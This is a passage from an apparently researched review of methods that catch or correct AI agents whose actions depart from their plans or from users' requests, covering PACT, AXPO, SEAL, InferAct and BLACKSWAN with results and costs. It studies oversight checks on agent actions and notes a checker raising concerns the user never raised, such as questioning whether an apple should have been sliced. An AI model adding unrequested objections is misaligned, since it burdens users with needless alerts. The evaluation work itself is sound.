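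All 23 cases involve a mistaken app launch at the start of a task. Phone tasks often begin with opening an app, so the agent may have launched one out of habit. The test shows that such failures can persist after both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on phone tasks. It cannot show how common they are or whether PACT corrects other kinds. It also doesn't show a benefit from plan protection, since action repair alone did nearly as well.

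A second, more varied sample of 30 steps gives some evidence about protection. Seventeen of the steps involved typing too early or skipping a selection. The original agent had generally planned these steps correctly but acted wrongly. When the new versions wrote their own reasoning, repair with selection planned correctly on 19 steps and also acted correctly on 13 of those. PACT planned correctly on 23 and also acted correctly on 19 of those.

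In one case, a pop-up covered the search field in the shopping app Myntra. PACT planned to close the pop-up and did so, while the version without protection planned to type and did that. Training without protection had apparently replaced a correct plan with a wrong one. But six steps out of 30 is a small difference, and the researchers did not rerun the original agent for comparison.

### The steps PACT leaves out

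PACT needs a recorded reference action for every training step. This is practical when people have already demonstrated the tasks, but harder in new environments. The method can also miss a correct plan that differs from the demonstration. For example, if either the on-screen back button or the phone's Back button would work, the selector protects only a plan to use the recorded one.

The plan must also be explicit enough for a program to check. An agent that writes "I'll send it now" has a clear intention, but the selector cannot match those words to coordinates, so the response gets the usual penalty if the action fails. Cai and colleagues suggest judging the meaning of plans and accepting several reference actions, although a model judge would make its own errors.

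The selector also excludes every step where the reference action is to finish, give an answer or ask the user for help. So if an agent correctly decides that a task is complete but then scrolls, PACT penalises the plan along with the scroll. The exclusion doesn't seem necessary, because a program could recognise a plan to finish as easily as a plan to press Back.

The published rules appear to treat premature stops differently. If the reference action and the plan are both to tap Send but the agent ends the task instead, the response can still be eligible. Cai and colleagues do not report how often this happened or whether PACT reduced it, so their results don't show whether this kind of training helps agents stop at the right time.

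Training the phone agent with PACT took about 123 hours on 32 processors, compared with 121 hours for ordinary GRPO. PACT doesn't slow the finished agent down, because the selection and correction happen only during training.

### Keeping the reasoning and retrying the tool call

A method can also look for a better action by trial and error, without a reference action. Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026) introduced AXPO in *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*. AXPO needs only a final answer that a program can check. They used it to train vision-language models that answer questions about images and can zoom in, run Python code or search the web.

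Under ordinary GRPO, these agents used a tool in only about 30% of attempts. On about 40% of the questions where they did use tools, every attempt that used one failed, so those tool calls received zero or negative advantage.

AXPO takes a failed attempt from such a group and keeps its reasoning up to the start of the first tool call. The model then generates four new versions of that call and continues from each one to a final answer. AXPO retries the calls the model was least confident about first, and the retries add at most 25% to the number of attempts.

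Suppose all eight attempts at a question fail, so GRPO learns nothing from them. AXPO retries one tool call four times, and one retry leads to the right answer. Using the sample standard deviation, the training signals are:

- **The successful retry** gets an advantage of +1.5 and the other three get −0.5, because AXPO compares the four only with one another.
- **The shared reasoning** gets a reward of 1 because at least one retry succeeded. Compared with the other seven attempts, which earned 0, this gives it an advantage of about +2.5.

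PACT checks a plan against a reference before removing a penalty from it. AXPO rewards the reasoning without checking it, which is riskier because a later step can correct an earlier mistake. In one published example, a trained agent calculates an area of 4, draws the figure in Python and then corrects its answer to 8. If this happened during a retry, AXPO would reward the reasoning that contained the wrong calculation.

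AXPO produced modest improvements over GRPO. For the 8-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 60.5% to 62.3%, and the share of questions with at least one right answer in four attempts rose from 74.0% to 75.8%. The 2- and 4-billion-parameter models also improved on both measures.

Tests on four of the benchmarks suggest that keeping the reasoning matters:

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy |
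|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.9% |
| GRPO with twice as many attempts | 52.4% |
| AXPO, but restarting from the question | 52.1% |
| AXPO, but without rewarding the shared reasoning | 51.4% |
| Full AXPO | 53.9% |

Doubling the number of attempts helped less than AXPO's smaller number of targeted retries, but the differences are only about 2 percentage points. The full method also increased tool use. Across the nine benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model used a tool in 82.9% of attempts after AXPO and 69.0% after GRPO. Kang and colleagues also found that the AXPO-trained model was more accurate on questions where both models used a tool, so more frequent tool use probably does not explain the whole improvement.

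The retries give only limited information about where the original attempts went wrong. They rescued about 12% of the failed groups according to the main text, or 15% according to an appendix. A successful retry could mean that the first call failed to carry out a good plan. But the retry also includes new reasoning after the tool returns its result, and that reasoning may be why it succeeded.

The new calls also varied more than the phone actions that Qu and colleagues generated from fixed reasoning. Across 16 calls generated from the same reasoning, a model judge found about three different intentions on average. A plan to tap Send allows very few actions, but reasoning such as "I need to look this up" allows many reasonable searches, so the variation doesn't mean that most of the calls contradicted the plan.

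AXPO cannot directly correct an agent that plans to use a tool but answers instead, because it retries only attempts that contain a tool call. In one example, the task was to find the number to the left of 1000 in a street photograph. The correct answer was 2563, part of a telephone number on a sign. The GRPO-trained agent wrote that it should try zooming in, but then decided that the question was about counting and answered 999. It had dropped its correct plan before acting, and its answer followed the new, wrong one. An AXPO-trained agent zoomed in on the sign and answered correctly. Using tools more often may have been enough to prevent the error.

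## Checking an action before it is carried out

PACT and AXPO change the model through training. Another approach leaves the model unchanged and checks its proposed actions against the agent's plan or the user's request before they take effect. Three such methods raised success rates, in one case by 25 percentage points over the best alternative. None of the published results show how many of the prevented errors were wrong actions that followed correct plans. The checks add delay and cost, and one wrongly flagged more than half of an agent's correct purchases.

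### Trying several movements in simulation

*Do What You Say* tests a check for robots controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. The model also writes a plan for each stage of the task. In one example, the plan is to pick up a can of soup, but the arm grasps the cream cheese.

The method, called SEAL, works as follows:

1. The model writes its next step, such as "pick up the soup".
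2. It generates ten different movement sequences for that step.
3. A simulator works out where each sequence leads.
4. GPT-4o compares images from before and after each sequence and judges whether the result fulfils the written step.
5. The robot carries out the first sequence that GPT-4o approves.

The aim is to minimise an alignment loss:

alignment loss = −E[R(outcome, plan)]

R measures whether the outcome satisfies the plan, and E is the average over the movements the model might make and their possible results. If R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, minimising the loss means making the robot as likely as possible to achieve its written plan. The researchers could not easily optimise this directly, so SEAL picks from a set of samples and uses GPT-4o's judgment in place of R.

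If each sequence independently has a 30% chance of achieving the plan, the chance that at least one of ten does is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Extra sequences do not help if the robot cannot perform the step at all.

The researchers tested SEAL on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting groceries in a basket, with 50 trials per task. These are the success rates after training on their largest dataset:

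| Test | Model alone | With SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Rephrased instructions | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described in other words | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or replaced | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of familiar tasks | 38% | 53% |

The paper's headline gain of up to 15%, measured in percentage points, comes from the last row. The benefit varied between tasks. Success at putting cream cheese and tomato sauce in the basket rose from 30% to 82%, but with milk and tomato sauce it rose only from 2% to 4%. With the smallest training set, SEAL did not help on new combinations, scoring 16% against 18% for the model alone, a difference of two trials in 100.

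The familiar tasks give the best evidence about action misalignment. After training on the smallest dataset, the model always wrote correct plans but still failed in 8% of trials, or 4% with SEAL. Some of these failures may have been clumsy attempts at the right object rather than action misalignment.

These results probably overstate how much SEAL would help a real robot. Each prediction came from a copy of the simulator used for the test, and once GPT-4o approved a sequence, the researchers moved every copy to that sequence's final state. The predictions were therefore exact, and the robot could in effect attempt each step ten times and keep an attempt that worked. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital replica, and errors in either would let some bad movements pass the check.

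### Robots that follow their own wrong reasoning

*OneTwoVLA* (Lin, Nai and colleagues, 2025) reports an apparently opposite finding, that the robot's actions consistently matched its reasoning even when the reasoning was wrong. In a cooking task, it sometimes misjudged where an ingredient was and reached for the place it had described. In tests with unfamiliar objects, it moved towards the object named in its reasoning even if the user had asked for another.

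The type of model does not explain the difference. The model in *Do What You Say* started from the same pre-trained robot model, π0, and followed OneTwoVLA's training recipe.

A more likely explanation is that the two papers use "agreement" in different senses. Lin and colleagues describe where the robot goes, while SEAL checks whether it achieves the planned result. A robot that reaches for the soup but drops it has followed its plan in the first sense but not the second. Lin and colleagues also show their robot dropping a plate and spilling orange juice, which SEAL's check would count as failures if the plan was to move the plate or pour the juice.

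The reasoning also differed in content. OneTwoVLA usually describes the scene, including where the relevant objects are, before it states the next step, whereas the plans in *Do What You Say* list only the steps. Although neither paper tests this, a written location may guide the arm more closely than an object's name does, and a wrong location would misdirect the arm.

*In-Context VLA* (2026) gives an example of each kind of failure on long LIBERO tasks. One robot approaches the wrong side of a door because its written rationale is wrong. Another fails to insert an object into a compartment because a small error in the object's angle makes it catch on the edge. Control errors like the second made up 69.4% of the remaining failures of the paper's own method. They are closer to an imprecise attempt (C = 1) than to action misalignment.

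Both findings can therefore be true, since a robot may usually try to do what it has written and still often fail. Grasping cream cheese instead of soup looks like a clearer departure from the plan, but *Do What You Say* does not count such cases separately from clumsy attempts to follow it. Lin and colleagues give examples of agreement but do not report how often it occurred, so such departures could also have happened in their tests.

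### Inferring what the agent is trying to do

SEAL would approve a robot that planned to fetch the wrong object and fetched it. *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) presents InferAct, which compares the agent's behaviour with the user's request rather than with its plan.

InferAct runs only when the agent is about to take an action marked in advance as critical, such as clicking "Buy Now". A model first infers from the agent's actions and their results what task the agent seems to be doing. It then judges whether completing that task would also fulfil the user's request. If not, InferAct alerts the user before the action takes effect. In one example, InferAct detects that the agent has selected custom-sized blackout shades when the user wants ones measuring 66 by 66 inches.

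The comparison allows an action to be more specific than the request, but not less. Buying a grey bench with metal legs fulfils a request for a bench, but buying just any bench does not fulfil a request for a grey one. When an action can occur partway through a task, InferAct also checks whether the agent is making correct progress.

Fang and colleagues tested it on three benchmarks, with GPT-4 Turbo as the agent:

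- **WebShop** has an agent buy products online. The critical action is the purchase.
- **HotPotQA** has an agent answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The critical action is the final answer.
- **ALFWorld** has an agent do simulated household tasks in text. The critical actions are cleaning, heating or cooling an object, and completing the task.

The purchase, the final answer and task completion are all terminating actions.

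The researchers compared InferAct with five other ways of using a model as a checker. The simplest was to ask the model whether the agent's work was correct. The other four were to take a majority vote over five answers, use the model's probability for "false", use its uncertainty, or combine separate ratings of every step. The researchers measured performance with macro-F1, which averages a method's score for identifying wrong actions and its score for identifying right ones, so a method that flags everything does badly.

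InferAct had the highest macro-F1 in eight of nine combinations of benchmark and checking model. The abstract reports an improvement of up to 20%, but in the results table the largest margin over the best alternative is 13 points (0.619 against 0.487), on WebShop with Llama-3-70B as the checker.

The published totals imply that, in that case, InferAct caught 149 of the agent's 182 wrong purchases and also flagged 53 of the 90 correct ones. It therefore made 86 errors, only slightly fewer than the 90 it would have made by flagging every purchase. The practical benefit was that the user had to review 202 purchases instead of 272, but 33 wrong purchases went through.

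### What correction by the user added

An alert helps only if someone can correct the agent. To test this at scale, Fang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo play the user. In each of up to three rounds, it compared the agent's choice with the correct one and wrote advice, and the agent tried again. The simulated user could review at most half of the tasks in each round, and false alarms counted toward this limit before correct alerts did.

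| Benchmark | Before correction | Best alternative checker | InferAct | User reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 30.0% | 42.7% | 47.7% | 57.0% |
| HotPotQA | 57.3% | 69.3% | 70.7% | 80.6% |
| ALFWorld | 64.9% | 81.3% | 85.1% | 87.3% |

Much of the improvement came from the advice. When the user told the agent only whether it was right or wrong, the success rate on WebShop rose to just 35.7%. The simulated user also knew the correct product, which a real shopper may not. Still, in a small trial on 100 WebShop tasks, advice from three people worked about as well as the model's. The success rate rose from 33% to about 50% with InferAct and 47% with the best alternative.

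None of this shows that the agent planned the right purchase and then clicked on the wrong one. Advice such as "look for the exact size" would correct a bad plan as well as a bad action.

### Looking for evidence that an action is wrong

InferAct works from what the agent has already seen, so it may miss an error that depends on something the agent never looked up. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, address this with BLACKSWAN, which searches for new evidence against an action. It checks every action that would change something, such as sending a message or deleting a file, in three steps:

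1. **Expect.** The model states what the action should accomplish.
2. **Suspect.** It lists up to five specific ways in which the action could be wrong.
3. **Test.** It investigates each suspicion using actions that only read information, then marks it as confirmed, dismissed or impossible to settle in advance.

The model must finish its list of suspicions about an action before it gathers evidence, so that it cannot list only those it expects to dismiss. If even one suspicion is confirmed, the action is blocked and the agent writes a replacement.

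In one task, a user asks the agent to disable the phone alarms for meetings that coworkers have cancelled by email. The agent searches for "cancel meeting", finds two emails and prepares to turn off two alarms. BLACKSWAN then checks whether the search missed cancellations worded differently, and finds an email titled "Skip this time?" that reads "Cannot make it." The agent then disables all three alarms. A rival method, ACCORD, looks for confirmation that an action is right. It searches for "cancel", finds the same two meetings and approves the agent's work.

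The agent's plan here was incomplete and its action followed the plan, so comparing the two would not have revealed the mistake. InferAct might also have approved the action, because nothing the agent had read mentioned a third cancellation.

Oh and colleagues tested BLACKSWAN mainly on AppWorld, a simulation of nine apps in which an agent writes code to carry out a user's requests. The table shows success rates on AppWorld's 417 hardest tasks, using Qwen3.5-27B with one worked example in the prompt. The ACE method gives the agent written advice drawn from training tasks.

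| Method | Thinking mode on | Thinking mode off |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| ACE | 65.5% | 56.3% |
| ACCORD, rebuilt by Oh and colleagues | 63.5% | 55.0% |
| ACCORD, as first published | 69.8% | not given |
| BLACKSWAN | 84.7% | 81.5% |

BLACKSWAN beat the best alternative by 14.9 percentage points with thinking mode and 25.2 without it. The margin without thinking mode depends partly on the prompt. With three worked examples instead of one, ACCORD reached about 69%, which would cut BLACKSWAN's lead to about 12 points.

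Looking for errors rather than confirmation explains only part of the improvement. Oh and colleagues compared the two approaches without thinking mode, varying whether the checker had to write its list in advance. With a written list, looking for errors gave 81.6% and looking for confirmation gave 76.0%. Without one, both gave about 73%. Even the weakest version did far better than the agent with no check, so the rest of the procedure must matter too.

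BLACKSWAN also raised the success rate on WebShop from 38.1% to 50.8%. On ALFWorld the agent already succeeded in 98.8% of tasks, which left little to improve.

### Which check catches which error

Suppose a user asks for a blue mug and the agent is about to buy one. If each check worked perfectly, the results would be:

| Plan | Action | Check against the plan | Check against the request |
|---|---|---|---|
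| Buy the blue mug | Buys the blue mug | Passes | Passes |
| **Buy the blue mug** | **Buys the red mug** | **Flags** | **Flags** |
| Buy the red mug | Buys the red mug | Passes | Flags |
| Buy the red mug | Buys the blue mug | Flags | Passes |

The second row shows action misalignment, which either check can catch. When the plan is wrong and the agent carries it out, only the check against the request catches the error. In the last row, the check against the plan would stop a purchase that happens to be right, although the faulty reasoning might still deserve attention.

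A check against the request can therefore catch more errors, but it is harder to perform because the checker has to work out whether the action is right. This is often difficult for model judges, even for a single tool call. A check against the plan only has to compare what the agent wrote with what it is about to do, but it needs a clear plan. SEAL gets one by having the robot write its next step in a fixed format.

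The two checks also lead to different repairs. An agent whose action contradicts a good plan can keep the plan and try again, as SEAL's robot does, but an agent with a wrong plan needs new information or advice. InferAct and BLACKSWAN do not separate these cases, so their success cannot show how common action misalignment is. Checking both the plan and the action against the request would separate the two cases.

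When an agent tries to end a task, BLACKSWAN checks which parts remain undone. It rejected the final action in only 20.7% of the tasks that ultimately failed, and in 2.9% of those that succeeded. These percentages are not exact rates of correct and false alarms, because a task would count as a success if a rejection led the agent to complete it.

Neither InferAct nor BLACKSWAN would reliably catch a missed stop. Both check only critical or state-changing actions, and an agent that keeps looking around takes no such action. A check against the plan could catch the missed stop if the agent had written that it was done.

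### False alarms, delay and cost

A false alarm does little harm in SEAL if another of the ten sequences is good. In InferAct it takes up the user's attention, and a user who has to approve many correct purchases may stop reading the alerts carefully. Some of InferAct's false alarms were based on concerns the user had not raised. After an agent correctly heated an apple and put it in the fridge, GPT-4 Turbo's output raised the question of whether the agent should have sliced the apple first.

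BLACKSWAN rejected 54.4% of the actions it checked, compared with 8.4% for ACCORD. Many of these rejections were probably justified, given how often the agent failed without a check, but Oh and colleagues do not report how many were mistaken. An agent can redraft an action up to three times, after which the last draft runs even if the check rejects it. This limit prevents endless redrafting but lets some errors through. Ambiguous requests are a particular problem because the check can reject every new draft for the same reason. Oh and colleagues suggest asking the user in such cases.

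Checking a plan can also make the action worse if the check is mistaken. *Counterfactual VLA* (2025) trains a driving model to check its own plan before acting. In one failure, the model first planned to stay in its lane, as the human driver did. It then generated reasoning that the left lane looked less congested and changed its plan to move into that lane.

The added computation varies widely:

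| Method | Without the check or with a simpler one | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL, average time per movement step | 147 ms with one sequence | 347 ms with ten |
| InferAct, per purchase | 1.2 seconds and $0.003 for a direct question | 4.1 seconds and $0.012 |
| BLACKSWAN, per hard AppWorld task | $0.047 | $0.447 |

Each GPT-4o judgment in SEAL takes 7 to 10 seconds. SEAL's averages spread that time over the many small movements in one planned step, but a real robot would have to wait for at least one full judgment before starting each step. In one of Lin and colleagues' cooking runs, the robot stopped to reason five times in 183 seconds. One GPT-4o judgment after each stop would add 35 to 50 seconds.

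BLACKSWAN's ninefold cost applies to Qwen3.5-27B with thinking mode on. Turning thinking mode off lowered the cost to $0.366 per task and still gave a success rate of 81.5%, so the check was a better use of computation than longer reasoning alone. BLACKSWAN helps less when the agent already does well. With GLM-5.3-Flash, it raised the success rate from 77.5% to 83.5% at 8.9 times the cost. The extra cost may be worthwhile before a large payment but would be hard to justify for actions the user can easily undo.
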